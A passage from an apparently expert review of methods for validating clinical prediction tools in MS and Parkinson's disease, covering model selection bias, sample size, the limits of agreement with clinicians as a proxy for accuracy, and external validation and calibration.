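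The P value looks too small even if the visits were independent. At 180 days, the hybrid's AUC was 0.015 higher than the forest's. For P < 0.001, the standard error of that difference would have to be below 0.005. Each AUC has a standard error of about 0.034, so their chance errors would need a correlation of about 0.99. They should be correlated, because both scores use the same records and the forest contributes to the hybrid, but 0.99 seems implausibly high when the students also contribute. With a correlation of 0.7, the P value would be about 0.6 (calculated). The hybrid may still be better, since it scored higher at all three time points, but those results overlap heavily and the study is too small to show whether it is. Tacchella and colleagues published the outcomes and predictions for each record, so anyone who could match the records to patients could redo the test.

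### Choosing the best of many models

Testing many models on the same patients and reporting only the best one exaggerates its performance. The best score usually comes from a good model that also benefited from chance, and that benefit will not carry over to new patients.

Suppose 43 models all have a true accuracy of 75%, and researchers test them on the same 100 patients. If the models' errors were unrelated, the best would score about 84% on average. Real models trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, which makes this overestimate smaller. If their scores had a correlation of 0.8, the best would average about 79%. An ordinary confidence interval around the best model's score is still centred too high, because it doesn't account for choosing that model by its score.

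Al-Shammri and colleagues tried 43 methods on their 15 patients and reported the best five. They measured performance by average precision, a version of the area under the precision-recall curve. All five methods scored 0.9766 for separating an EDSS of 1 or less from higher scores. With the boundary at 2.5, all five scored 0.9379, but the confidence intervals were wide, from about 0.55 to 0.99, because only ten visits had an EDSS of 2.5 or more. The paper nevertheless describes the confidence limits as well above 0.90.

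The five methods reported as best for predicting new brain lesions all scored 0.6238, and did so again after the team changed one of the inputs. Different methods should not tie to four decimal places, which suggests that the models were not using the inputs at all. Four of the five are methods in the WEKA software package that tune or combine other models. By default, the model inside them ignores the inputs and returns the share of each category in the training data. The fifth reads only text. If the team left the defaults in place, all five methods made the same constant prediction.

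A constant guess can still get a strange result in this kind of test. Removing a patient with many high EDSS scores lowers the share of high scores in the training data, so the guess for that patient falls when it should rise. If someone then mixed up which category was positive, a terrible result would look excellent. This is speculation, but the data are public and another team could check it.

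Researchers can also choose how to combine predictions. Tacchella and colleagues tried a hybrid without squared ranks and one without ranks, and both did worse than the reported hybrid on the same records. The reported hybrid was therefore the best of at least three, which is another reason to doubt its small advantage.

The remedy is to make all the choices on one group of patients and test the chosen model once on another. Bejarano, Bianco and colleagues (2011) came close to this in *Computational classifiers for predicting the short-term course of Multiple sclerosis*. In 51 Spanish patients, they compared several kinds of model and selected the most informative inputs for each. A neural network best predicted the change in EDSS over two years, with an accuracy of 80% and a kappa of 0.54. They then tested the network in 96 patients from Milan, where its accuracy was 81%.

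The Milan result is much better evidence than the Spanish one because lucky selection could not have inflated it, though its interval is still wide, at about 72% to 88% (calculated). Bejarano and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 14 points for the Spanish accuracy. This describes how much accuracy varied between test groups of about five patients each, and should not be read as a margin of error.

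The choice between models with nearly equal scores can matter a great deal to individual patients. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* reports that models for detecting blood clots in the leg performed similarly overall but gave the same person very different predictions. A small test set cannot show which prediction to trust.

### How many patients a validation study needs

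Researchers long relied on rules of thumb to decide how large a test set should be. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on the tool and the spread of its predictions.

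A simulation of a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19 illustrates the danger of small samples. It generated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each, in a population where the model's probabilities were exactly right. Among patients with a forecast of 90%, the estimated frequency of deterioration ranged from about 60% to 100% between studies. Many of these studies would have wrongly found the model badly calibrated.

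Their method starts from the precision that researchers want. For each measure, they choose an acceptable width for the confidence interval, assume a plausible true value, usually from the study that built the tool, and calculate the sample size. The largest result is the minimum for the study. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, added formulas for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, the predictive values and F1. For the COVID-19 model, with a 10% threshold for the measures that need one, the two papers give these figures:

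| Measure | Width of 95% interval | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.10 | 347 |
| Accuracy | 0.10 | 385 |
| Observed events divided by predicted events | 0.22 | 423 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.10 | 933 |
| Calibration slope | 0.30 | 949 |

The study would need 949 patients, of whom about 408 would deteriorate. That is twice the more generous rule of thumb.

The number of patients needed to estimate accuracy is p(1 − p) divided by the square of the target standard error, where p is the expected accuracy. A tool with an expected accuracy of 85% needs 196 patients for a confidence interval 0.10 wide. For sensitivity, p is the expected sensitivity, and the result must also be divided by the prevalence of the outcome. If the expected sensitivity is 80%, an interval of the same width requires about 1,230 patients when 20% have the outcome, and more than 6,000 when 4% do, as in the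 Italian register (calculated).

These formulas use the Wald interval, which performs poorly for proportions near 100%. Whittle and colleagues calculate that 42 patients are enough for the COVID-19 model's expected sensitivity of 98.8%. Only about 18 of the 42 would deteriorate, and even if the model flagged all 18, the Wilson interval would be 82% to 100%. They report that a better method, the Agresti-Coull interval, also gives 42, but the formula they print gives well over 100. The error is harmless in their example because the calibration slope requires far more patients.

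Two papers from 2026 extend this approach. In *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues replace the single assumed value for a tool's performance with a range of plausible values, because researchers do not know its true performance before the study. Researchers can then choose a sample size that gives, for example, a 90% chance of a narrow enough interval. Sadatsafavi and colleagues found that deciding whether to use the COVID-19 model, judged by net benefit, required considerably fewer patients than estimating its calibration precisely.

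Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, include uncertainty from the training data, which ordinary intervals leave out. The same method would have produced a somewhat different tool from different patients. In their case study, training data accounted for 12% of the total uncertainty in the Brier score but 78% in the calibration slope. When most of the uncertainty comes from the training data, a larger test set will not reduce it much. A hospital considering one finished tool can reasonably use the ordinary interval, which describes that tool. The wider interval, which includes the training-data uncertainty, matters more to researchers deciding whether to rebuild the tool with more data.

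Most studies of medical AI give no reason for their sample size, and *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility of AI-based prediction* (2025) discusses how this could harm patients. In MS research, the sample size calculation must also allow for repeated visits, because the standard formulas assume independent cases. A study that needed 949 independent cases would need about 3,450 visits by 550 patients if its visits were like those in Rome, with a correlation of 0.5 between visits by the same patient.

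## What agreement implies about accuracy when clinicians can be wrong

A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of how often a tool agrees with clinicians, but it doesn't correct the clinicians' mistakes. When a label is wrong, matching it raises a tool's agreement score and giving the right answer lowers it. Agreement can therefore be higher or lower than accuracy. The size of the gap depends on how often the clinicians are right and whether the tool makes the same mistakes as they do.

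### The range of possible accuracy

Suppose a neurologist predicts whether each of 100 patients will reach EDSS 6 within three years, and is right about 80 of them. A tool agrees with the neurologist on 85. Because there are only two possible answers, the tool is right when it agrees with a correct neurologist or disagrees with a mistaken one.

At worst, all 15 disagreements concern patients whom the neurologist judged correctly, so the tool repeats all 20 of the neurologist's mistakes, adds 15 of its own, and is correct for 65 patients. At best, all 15 concern patients whom the neurologist misjudged, so the tool repeats only five mistakes and is correct for 95 patients.

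For the general case, let a be the rate of agreement, c the neurologist's accuracy, and x the share of patients for whom the two agree and the neurologist is right. The other three shares follow by subtraction:

- **They agree and the neurologist is wrong:** a − x
- **They disagree and the neurologist is right:** c − x
- **They disagree and the neurologist is wrong:** 1 − a − c + x

The tool's accuracy is x plus the last of these shares, or 1 − a − c + 2x. No share can be negative, so x is at least 0 and at least a + c − 1, and it cannot exceed either a or c. Putting these extremes into the formula gives the limits:

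|a + c − 1| ≤ tool's accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − c|

With agreement fixed at 85%, the limits are:

| Neurologist's accuracy | Tool's lowest possible accuracy | Tool's highest possible accuracy | Smallest share of patients both get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 0% |
| 90% | 75% | 95% | 0% |
| 80% | 65% | 95% | 5% |
| 70% | 55% | 85% | 15% |
| 60% | 45% | 75% | 25% |

The tool's agreement with the neurologist is certain to equal its accuracy only when the neurologist is always right. When the agreement rate, a, and the neurologist's accuracy, c, are both above one half, the width of the range of possible accuracies for the tool is twice the disagreement rate or twice the neurologist's error rate, whichever is smaller. These limits treat a and c as exact, so sampling error in a small study widens the range.

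The upper limit shows that a tool can be more accurate than the clinician whose labels it is scored against. The developers of the Huntington's smartwatch score believe theirs is. The agreement rate does not support such a claim, because it is equally compatible with a tool much less accurate than the clinician.

### When agreement proves that errors are related

If the tool's mistakes had nothing to do with the neurologist's, the two would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong. With t as the tool's accuracy, the agreement would be:

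a = t × c + (1 − t) × (1 − c)

For a neurologist who is right 80% of the time, this simplifies to 0.2 + 0.6t. Even a perfect tool would agree with that neurologist for only 80% of patients, and a worse tool would agree less. For any c above one half, agreement cannot exceed c if the errors are independent. So 85% agreement with this neurologist proves that the errors are related.

The tool and the neurologist may make the same errors even if neither influenced the other. If 20 of 100 patients reach EDSS 6 and both answer "no" for everyone, they agree completely and share all 20 errors. Errors also coincide when both rely on the same facts, when developers trained the tool on neurologists' labels, or when some patients are hard to judge.

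Even when agreement is below c, two raters may both be wrong more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Ebke and colleagues put the surprise question to neurologists and a palliative care physician at a German clinic. The neurologists were right about one-year survival 80.9% of the time and the palliative care physician 69.9%, and they agreed on 73.8% of patients. If that agreement rate also held for the patients whom the researchers later traced, the rate and the neurologists' accuracy alone would put the palliative care physician's accuracy anywhere from 55% to 93%. With independent errors, doctors with the reported accuracies would agree on only 62% of patients and both be wrong about 5.7%. Agreement of 73.8% implies that both were wrong about 11.5%, twice as many. The figures from 55% onward are calculated from the reported rates.

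### Why two sets of labels cannot reveal a shared error

That last calculation was possible only because the researchers found out who had died. Suppose two hospitals each compare a tool's labels with a neurologist's for 100 patients and get the same table of counts. The tool and the neurologist both label 70 patients relapsing-remitting and 15 secondary progressive, and disagree about the other 15. All 85 shared labels are correct at the first hospital, but at the second, 20 of the 70 patients labelled relapsing-remitting have already entered the progressive phase. Percentage agreement, kappa and AC1 are still the same at both hospitals, because they are calculated only from the table.

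Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, proves the general rule that an error common to both sources does not change any measure based on whether their answers match. The error flips both answers, so they still match. Gun tested this outside medicine, with four language models that searched company filings for numerical conditions attached to loans. There, a reader can check the answers against the whole document. About 5% of the filings that all four models had marked "no" did state such a condition (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%). Other language models did most of this checking, so the 5% figure may contain errors too.

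Gun traced all 16 missed filings in the main sample to rules that the four models shared, such as which passages they received. A Dawid-Skene model fitted to the four models' answers estimated the chance of a missed condition in a unanimous "no" at below one in 10,000. It could not detect mistakes that all four models made, because it had only their answers to compare.

Tools and neurologists also use the same scoring rules. If both rely on the EDSS, both may miss the loss of hand function in a patient who already walks with a cane, because the scale gives it little weight at that level of disability. Asking a third neurologist to score the same records on the EDSS would not expose the error. A test of hand function might, because it adds information that neither the tool nor the neurologists used.

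### Agreement and outcome in the same 30 patients

*Large Language Models Versus Clinicians in Predicting Recovery* (Taga-Senirli, Harper and colleagues, 2026) measured both agreement and accuracy for the same forecasts. The patients had sudden sensorineural hearing loss, in which hearing in one ear fails within three days. This acute ear disorder is a poor model of MS or Parkinson's disease, but a hearing test shows the outcome within a month.

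Three ear, nose and throat specialists and three language models received the same information about 30 patients at a Turkish hospital, including the first hearing chart and the treatment given. Without knowing the outcomes, each rated the chance of recovery as low, moderate or high. The researchers measured agreement with linear weighted kappa. To measure accuracy, they counted "high" as a forecast of recovery and the other two ratings as a forecast of no recovery. Nine patients recovered most or all of their hearing, and 21 did not.

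The average kappas and AUCs below are calculated from the published tables.

| | Average kappa with the other five | Accuracy | Right among the 21 who did not recover | Right among the 9 who recovered | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1** | 0.59 | 76.7% | 18 | 5 | 0.81 |
| **Expert 2** | 0.37 | 86.7% | 20 | 6 | 0.88 |
| **Expert 3** | 0.49 | 60.0% | 14 | 4 | 0.62 |
| **ChatGPT** | 0.58 | 70.0% | 16 | 5 | 0.73 |
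| **Gemini** | 0.59 | 70.0% | 14 | 7 | 0.78 |
| **Claude** | 0.54 | 70.0% | 17 | 4 | 0.72 |
| **Always "no recovery"** | – | 70.0% | 21 | 0 | 0.50 |

ChatGPT and Expert 1 agreed more than any other pair, with a kappa of 0.72. A study using Expert 1 as its reference standard could have reported "substantial" agreement for a model that was no more accurate than a constant guess. The models' AUCs show that they had some ability to rank patients, but readers could not have judged how much from the agreement score.

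In this group, a rater's agreement with the others was a bad guide to accuracy. Expert 2 agreed least with the others and was the most accurate, but Expert 3 had the second-lowest average agreement and was the least accurate.

Thirty cases are too few to establish that Expert 2 is more accurate than the models. The 95% interval for accuracy is 70% to 95% for Expert 2 and 52% to 83% for each model, and the differences were not significant in paired tests (P values of about 0.2). Expert 2 was also the best of six raters, so chance probably contributed to the high score.

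The accuracy ranking also depends on the cut-off. If "moderate" counts as a forecast of recovery, Expert 2's accuracy drops to 60.0%, below the 63.3% of Expert 1 and Gemini (calculated). Expert 2 still has the highest AUC, which uses all three ratings. Taga-Senirli and colleagues suggest that the models and Expert 1 followed textbook reasoning based on the initial hearing loss, while Expert 2 applied thresholds learned from experience. This explanation may be right, but the ratings alone are not enough to confirm it.

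### How well neurologists forecast

The limits on a tool's accuracy are useful only if somebody has measured c. Mahes, Macchi and colleagues (2024) came close to measuring it for Parkinson's disease and related disorders in *The “Surprise Question” for Prognostication in People With Parkinson’s Disease*. They asked 34 neurologists the one-year surprise question about 301 patients.

Of the 136 patients whose death within the year would not have surprised the neurologists, 25 died. Of the 165 whose death would have surprised them, six died. If "not surprised" counts as a forecast of death, the neurologists were right about 184 of the 301 patients, or 61.1%. A forecast of survival for everyone would have been right for 89.7% (both percentages are calculated from these counts).

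That comparison is too harsh, because a neurologist who thinks a patient has a 20% risk of dying may well answer "not surprised" without expecting the death. The answers were still informative, as death within the year was five times as common in the "not surprised" group (18.4% against 3.6%). However, the patients had joined a palliative care trial because their neurologists had identified a need for such care, so the results may not apply to an ordinary Parkinson's clinic.

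Still, if a tool validated against these neurologists' answers agreed with them for 85% of patients, its accuracy against actual survival would be between 46% and 76% (calculated). Even at 76%, it would be less accurate than predicting survival for everyone.

The German neurologists were also right less often than the constant guess, which would have been correct for 85.6% of their patients. *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, 2024) reports a pooled sensitivity of 0.69 across 56 groups of patients from many specialties, so clinicians would have been surprised by about three in ten of the deaths.

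The organisers of a 2012 ALS prediction contest compared algorithms with specialists. Twelve clinicians from seven countries received three months of data on 14 trial participants and forecast how quickly each would decline over the next nine months. The two winning algorithms had smaller errors than any of the clinicians or their combined forecast.

The clinicians worked from anonymous data and never met the patients, which took away one of their advantages. The algorithms may have had an unfair advantage, because their training data may have included the outcomes of some of the 14 patients. The organisers chose those 14 to represent all 1,822 patients in the contest, about half of whom had supplied training data.

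ALS usually advances fast enough that researchers can check a model's predictions against actual survival instead of clinicians' forecasts. Beaulieu, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a machine learning-based survival prediction model for ALS*, validated their model on the survival of 403 patients with advanced disease whose data they had not used to train it.

Evidence of this kind is scarce for MS. Heesen and colleagues note that patients and physicians increasingly face early treatment decisions that require an individual prognosis. But they compared physicians' estimates only with a tool's, so their study gives no value for c. Nobody yet knows which row of the table of limits applies to a tool that agrees with neurologists' forecasts in MS.

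### When treatment changes the outcome

Checking forecasts against outcomes is also difficult, because doctors act on what they expect. Suppose a tool correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 60% risk of reaching EDSS 6 if they stay on their current drug. Their neurologist also expects a bad course and switches them all to a stronger drug that halves the risk. About 30 of them reach EDSS 6, so the tool appears to have overestimated the risk twofold. The neurologist's forecast looks just as inaccurate, although acting on it prevented about 30 patients from reaching EDSS 6.

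The reverse error is more dangerous. A tool trained on the records of these treated patients would predict a 30% risk for similar patients. If a clinic withheld the stronger drug because of that prediction, about 60 in 100 of them would reach EDSS 6.

In real records, the effects of treatment are hard to separate from the course of the disease. In the French cohort that Lebrun-Frenay and colleagues followed, neurologists judged that 8.1% of patients who took the drug glatiramer acetate for the full five years had become secondary progressive, compared with 20.9% of those who stopped. The drug may have delayed progression, but patients whose disease is getting worse are also more likely to stop a drug that doesn't seem to be working. Either explanation could produce this difference.

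A forecast therefore needs to specify the assumed treatment. The raters in the hearing-loss study knew which treatment each patient had received, so they were forecasting recovery with that treatment. A neurologist choosing between two MS drugs needs a forecast for each drug, but each patient's record shows the outcome on only one.

### Ten ways to label an unknowable outcome

Sometimes a treatment decision makes it impossible to check the prognosis behind it. Many people resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma on life support. When the doctors see no chance of recovery, most families choose to withdraw life support, and the patient dies whether or not the doctors were right.

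Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 such patients at one American medical centre. The outcome was known for 1,026. The other 1,650 had died after doctors withdrew life support. The team trained ten models of the same type, which differed only in how they treated these 1,650 patients. The methods fall into four groups:

- **Leave the patients out**, in one version giving extra weight to similar patients whose outcomes are known.
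- **Assume that the doctors were right**, and label every one of them "no recovery".
- **Copy the outcome** of the most similar patient who stayed on life support.
- **Use expert estimates.** A panel of 38 specialists had reviewed most of the cases, with at least three specialists for each. Some models used all their estimates or the average, one used the most optimistic, and others used only cases on which the specialists agreed.

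The ten models performed almost identically on patients with known outcomes, with AUCs between 0.921 and 0.927, but their predictions differed widely for patients whose life support had been withdrawn. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for continuing life support. The model that assumed the doctors were right put 52.0% of the patients withdrawn from life support at or below that threshold, compared with 30.1% for the basic model that left these patients out, 23.4% for the model that copied outcomes, and 0.6% for the model that used the most optimistic expert.

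For 323 patients (19.6%), at least one model gave a chance of 1% or less while another gave more than 10%. The models also ranked patients differently, with 74 patients in the bottom third according to one model and in the top third according to another. Recalibration could not fix this because it requires outcomes that nobody has.

Some of the spread comes from extreme choices, because one model used the most optimistic of three experts and the team converted each expert's answer to the top of its range. But the result does not depend on that model. For 202 patients, the estimate was 1% or less under the model that assumed the doctors were right and more than 10% under the one that copied outcomes. The models also disagreed less about patients with known outcomes, so ordinary variation between models does not explain the whole difference.

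The ten models' similar AUCs are less surprising given that all ten trained on the same known outcomes. Models with similar AUCs can also differ in calibration, even among patients whose outcomes are known. Neither point weakens Schoeffer and colleagues' practical conclusion that the usual test does not help in choosing between the ten.

Using a clinician's judgement as the reference standard assumes that the clinician was right. Suppose doctors wrongly believe that a certain kind of patient never wakes up, so they always withdraw life support from those patients. The patients all die, and the records seem to confirm the belief. A model trained on these records would agree closely with the doctors, and the next hospital to use it would get the same wrong predictions. Researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

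### What carries over to slow diseases

In MS, too, neurologists tend to give stronger drugs to patients they expect to do badly, so records contain few such patients who went without strong treatment. Two tools could perform equally well on the patients in the records and still predict opposite outcomes for a high-risk patient who doesn't get the drug. The same can happen with patients who drop out of follow-up, if they differ from those who stay.

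Other parts of the cardiac-arrest study do not apply to MS. Starting an MS drug changes the outcome, but neurologists can still measure the EDSS three years later. Researchers can therefore check a forecast of disability under usual care against a real outcome, which they cannot do for cardiac-arrest patients whose life support was withdrawn. Neurologists also disagree about whom to treat aggressively, so similar patients receive different drugs, and researchers can compare them with some caution. After cardiac arrest, doctors withdraw life support from nearly everyone with certain signs, which leaves no comparison group. An MS patient whose forecast proves wrong can also usually change treatment, although lost function may not return.

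The placebo arms of older drug trials also show how MS develops without these drugs, at least for a few years. The tool in Heesen and colleagues' study is based on such data. Its estimates have a clear meaning, but patients in old trials may differ from those in clinics today.

ALS is more like the cardiac-arrest case once breathing fails, because survival then depends partly on whether the patient chooses to use a ventilator. Patients who decline may die within weeks, while those who accept may live for years. Many ALS studies therefore count permanent ventilation together with death.

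### The case for clinicians' labels

The most practical argument for using clinicians' labels is that waiting for long-term outcomes takes too long. In the Swedish register, Ramanujam and colleagues found a median of 25 years from the first symptoms of MS to secondary progression, as judged by the neurologists' labels. If a tool were tested by following newly diagnosed patients until that outcome, both the tool and the drugs in its training data would be obsolete before the test ended. Earlier outcomes, such as disability after three years, are more practical but miss most of what patients want to know.

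Clinicians also notice things that scales leave out. Of the 78 French patients whom neurologists judged to be secondary progressive but who did not meet the fixed rule, 35 had relapsed in the previous year. A patient who has relapses can still worsen steadily between them, so the neurologist may have been right and the rule too strict. The other 43 (calculated) had no relapse and failed to meet the rule only because their EDSS had not risen by a full point. Some of them may have had losses that the EDSS barely registers, and some may have been mislabelled. Doctors' decisions in the cardiac-arrest cases likewise drew on conversations with families and on medical details that the dataset lacked.

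The same limits apply when a tool is checked against a later outcome, because the follow-up EDSS rating can also be wrong. If that rating puts patients on the correct side of EDSS 6 in 90% of cases, a tool that matches it 85% of the time has a true accuracy between 75% and 95%.

For the phases of MS, it is unclear what c would measure. If the phases are divisions that experts drew across a gradual change, a borderline patient may have no true phase for the neurologist to get wrong. In that case, a tool can do no better than reproduce the consensus of good neurologists. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend something similar for outcomes that cannot be known. A tool could show doctors how experts have judged similar patients instead of predicting recovery, as long as its users understand that it predicts expert judgment.

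These arguments are convincing for a label that describes the patient's present state, but much weaker for a forecast. Whether a patient will need a cane in three years is a matter of fact, even though we have to wait to find out. The available studies of neurologists' forecasts give little reason to use their opinion in place of the actual outcome.

Researchers can reduce the wait by choosing which patients to follow up. Only patients on whom the tool and the neurologist disagree affect the difference in accuracy between the two, as in McNemar's test. In the example with 85% agreement, that is 15 patients in 100. If the tool is right about nine of them and the neurologist about six, the tool is three percentage points more accurate. To learn how accurate either one is, researchers must also follow a random sample of the patients on whom the two agreed, because any errors they share are among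 those patients.

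## Evidence needed before a tool is relied on in clinic

A tool whose forecasts came true at one hospital may still fail at another or make no difference to patients. Before relying on it, neurologists also need to know five things that a high score for agreement with clinicians does not show: whether it ranks patients correctly at new centres, whether its probabilities are accurate there, whether it forecasts something that matters to patients, whether it works about equally well for different groups, and whether using it leads to better decisions or better health.

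### Performance at new centres

According to *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". A good result applies to the places and period in which the tool was tested. If a tool has learned one hospital's labelling habits, those habits will raise its measured agreement with that hospital's clinicians. External validation avoids this by comparing the tool's forecasts with what later happened to patients elsewhere.

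*Machine-learning-based prediction of disability progression in multiple sclerosis* (De Brouwer, Becker and colleagues, 2024) is the earlier benchmark in MS. The study used data from the MSBase register, covering 146 centres in 40 countries. The 15,240 patients reported in the abstract are those with at least six EDSS scores in the previous three years and three months. The main results come from 26,246 patients with at least three. Each suitable visit could serve as the start of a forecast, which gave 283,115 cases.

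The models predicted whether a patient's EDSS would be higher two years later, with a confirmed rise lasting at least six months. De Brouwer and colleagues used about 60% of the data for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, keeping all patients from the same centre in the same set. Across five different splits, the AUC averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.01. This is near the bottom of the 0.64 to 0.89 range for earlier MS models, but many of those models were tested under easier conditions. An AUC of 0.71 at clinics whose data were not used in training may be better evidence than 0.85 at the clinic that built the tool.

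The small standard deviation applies to large groups of centres. Results for single small centres varied much more, as chance alone would cause, so a neurologist at one of them can't be sure how well the model works there. All the centres also belong to the same register, and most are specialist clinics. The model was tested at new centres, but only over the same period. The calendar year of the visit was one of its most important inputs, and the data end in September 2020, so a clinic using the model today would be applying it to years the data don't cover.

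The University of Miami's *Can AI Models Identify Parkinson's Patients at Risk for Faster Decline?* describes models built with data from 1,602 people in one research programme and tested on 541 from a separate one. The best models had AUCs above 0.80 for rapid decline over three to five years, and performance was similar in both groups. Brain-scan measurements added little to what neurologists already record. The researchers want more validation before anyone uses the models in a clinic.

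### Calibration at those centres

Clinicians' yes-or-no labels contain no probabilities, so researchers cannot use agreement with them to check whether a tool is calibrated at a new centre. They need enough outcomes from that centre to compare predicted with observed risk.

De Brouwer and colleagues adjusted the models' probabilities using one group of centres, then tested them at another. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, was 7 percentage points for the main model, with a standard deviation of 4 points across the five splits. That is a large error when only 11.6% of cases ended in progression. The model's calibration was therefore not stable between groups of centres, although its ranking was.

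A clinic that wanted to use the tool's probabilities should first check them against its own patients' outcomes and adjust them if necessary, because the paper gives limited evidence that the calibration is good. Its plot shows forecasts of up to 30% closely matching the observed frequencies, but only for the first of the five splits. The Brier score of 0.10 adds little reassurance, since a forecast of 11.6% for everyone would score about 0.103 (calculated).

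### Two five-year predictors

Fuchs, Schoonheim and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting disease progression in multiple sclerosis with clinically accessible information and technology*, used MSBase data to develop two tools that make predictions five years ahead. All 34,510 patients were adults who had relapsing-remitting MS at the start.

The study used two outcomes. The clinical outcome was a neurologist's judgement that the patient had become secondary progressive, which applied to 9.8% of patients. The objective outcome was the MSBase rule that Ramanujam and colleagues applied in Sweden, but this study included the score for the movement pathways and required confirmation after three months. Of the 23,102 patients with enough data, 21.0% met the rule. In Sweden, by contrast, the rule classified far fewer patients as progressive than the neurologists did. One likely reason for the difference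 is that many Swedish patients had progressed before their recorded scores began, while everyone in this study started in the relapsing phase.

DAAE-M gives 0 to 12 points for disease duration, age, age at onset and EDSS. The doctor then looks up the risk for that score and the type of drug. ELIE is a regression model that needs software. It can make a new forecast at every visit, using the patient's drug history up to that day.

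| | DAAE-M | ELIE |
|---|---|---|
| **Neurologist's diagnosis:** observed risk, lowest to highest group | 3.1% to 33.4% (four groups) | 0.3% to 18.8% (ten groups) |
| **MSBase rule:** observed risk, lowest to highest group | 7.7% to 39.7% (four groups) | 0.7% to 29.9% (ten groups) |
| **AUC**, diagnosis / rule | 0.81 / 0.75, in artificially balanced data | 0.77 / 0.76 |
| **Brier score**, diagnosis / rule | 0.08 / 0.16 | 0.057 / 0.084 |

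The strongest evidence is for DAAE-M against the neurologist's diagnosis. Its developers built the original score at a single American centre and excluded those patients from this study, so the result is an external validation in many countries. Observed risk matched predicted risk in three of the four groups. The other tests were easier; for the rule, Fuchs and colleagues chose new cut-offs for the score and checked them in a random fifth of the patients. They also tested ELIE on a random fifth, so the same neurologist may have contributed patients to both the training and test sets.

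DAAE-M's AUCs look too high. To balance the two outcomes, the team used a method that creates artificial patients resembling real ones. The balanced data contain 10,173 patients who became secondary progressive, exactly three times the 3,391 real ones, so about two-thirds of them were presumably artificial. This balancing was unnecessary because the AUC does not depend on how common the outcome is. The four risk groups alone give AUCs of about 0.73 for the diagnosis and 0.68 for the rule (calculated), and the full score would probably do slightly better. *Machine learning-based stratification of mild cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease* added artificial patients only during training and tested its models on real ones, which is better practice.

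Progression was rarer in ELIE's data, which lowers the Brier score for any forecast, so ELIE's lower scores are not evidence that it is a better tool than DAAE-M. Giving every patient the average risk would score about 0.060 for ELIE's diagnosis outcome and 0.089 for DAAE-M's (calculated), and both tools beat that by a small margin.

The published table of DAAE-M risks under the MSBase rule mistakenly lists the cut-offs for the other outcome, which could mislead a doctor. In the table, a patient with seven points is at low risk (14.5%), but according to the text, that patient belongs to the high-risk group (38.8%).

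### Outcomes that matter to patients

A patient with multiple sclerosis may want to know whether they will still be able to walk to the shops, keep their job or think clearly. A neurologist's label may not cover these outcomes, so a tool can agree with it perfectly without predicting any of them. The right test is a cohort study that follows patients for years and records such outcomes directly, preferably ones that patients helped to choose.

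The two MS studies provide only part of this evidence. A confirmed rise in EDSS matters more to patients than a change of label, but De Brouwer and colleagues expected around 20% of such rises to reverse in the long run. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their tools covers fatigue or cognition.

In a study of 88 people with early Parkinson's disease, researchers tried to connect a tool's categories to everyday life. The tool comes from *MRI-based multivariate gray matter volumetric distance for predicting motor symptom progression* (Vijayakumari, Fernandez and Walter, 2023). It uses age, sex, the first motor score and a single number for how far a patient's brain volumes differ from those of healthy people to sort patients into faster and slower progressors. Faster progressors are those whose motor scores off medication rise by more than nine points in four years.

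The tool classified 24 of 27 test patients correctly, which gives the reported accuracy of 89%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 96% (calculated). The published sensitivity and specificity are predictive values, because the paper swaps false positives and false negatives. The corrected figures show that the tool correctly classified 14 of 15 slower progressors and 10 of 12 faster ones.

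Ambili Vijayakumari and Teixeira dos Santos, in *MRI-Based Machine Learning Classifier and its Association with Motor Progression*, a 2026 conference abstract, then compared 42 faster and 46 slower progressors on measures that clinics commonly collect:

| Over four years | Faster (42) | Slower (46) |
|---|---|---|
| Average worsening in motor problems of daily life, in points | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Average loss of independence, in percentage points | 9.3 | 4.9 |
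| Medication, levodopa equivalent per day | 423 mg | 278 mg |
| Clinically meaningful worsening in daily life | 81% | 52% |
| Moved up at least one disease stage | 62% | 28% |

All these differences were statistically significant. There was no statistically significant difference in the share of patients who lost at least 10% of their independence or in the share whose medication rose quickly.

This is the right kind of check, but it may not have tested the tool. The preprint *Evaluating an MRI-Based Machine Learning Classifier for Parkinson's Progression* describes the groups as the classifier's output, but their sizes and average starting scores are identical to those of the groups that Vijayakumari and colleagues formed in 2023 from patients' actual motor decline. A classifier that made three mistakes in 27 test patients would be unlikely to reproduce those groups exactly. If the study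 compared the groups based on actual decline, it shows that patients whose examination scores worsened most also lost more daily function over the same four years, which is useful to know but isn't a prediction. Even if the groups do come from the classifier, it was trained on most of the 88 patients.

The categories would also be a poor guide to an individual patient's daily life. Predicting meaningful worsening for patients in the "faster" category and none for those in the "slower" category would be right for 56 of the 88 patients (64%). Predicting meaningful worsening for everyone would be right for 58 (66%). These figures are calculated.

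### Performance across patient groups

Both an average score and agreement with clinicians can hide poor performance in a minority of patients. If neurologists recognise progression later in one group, a tool trained on their labels will learn the same delay, and its agreement with them will be equally high in every group. Researchers need to measure outcomes in the same way for everyone and report results for each group separately. Each group must include enough patients, so the study has to be larger than one designed only to measure overall performance.

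De Brouwer and colleagues give separate results by disease course and by disability at the time of the forecast. These are for their main model:

| | AUC | Precision-recall area | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relapsing-remitting** | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
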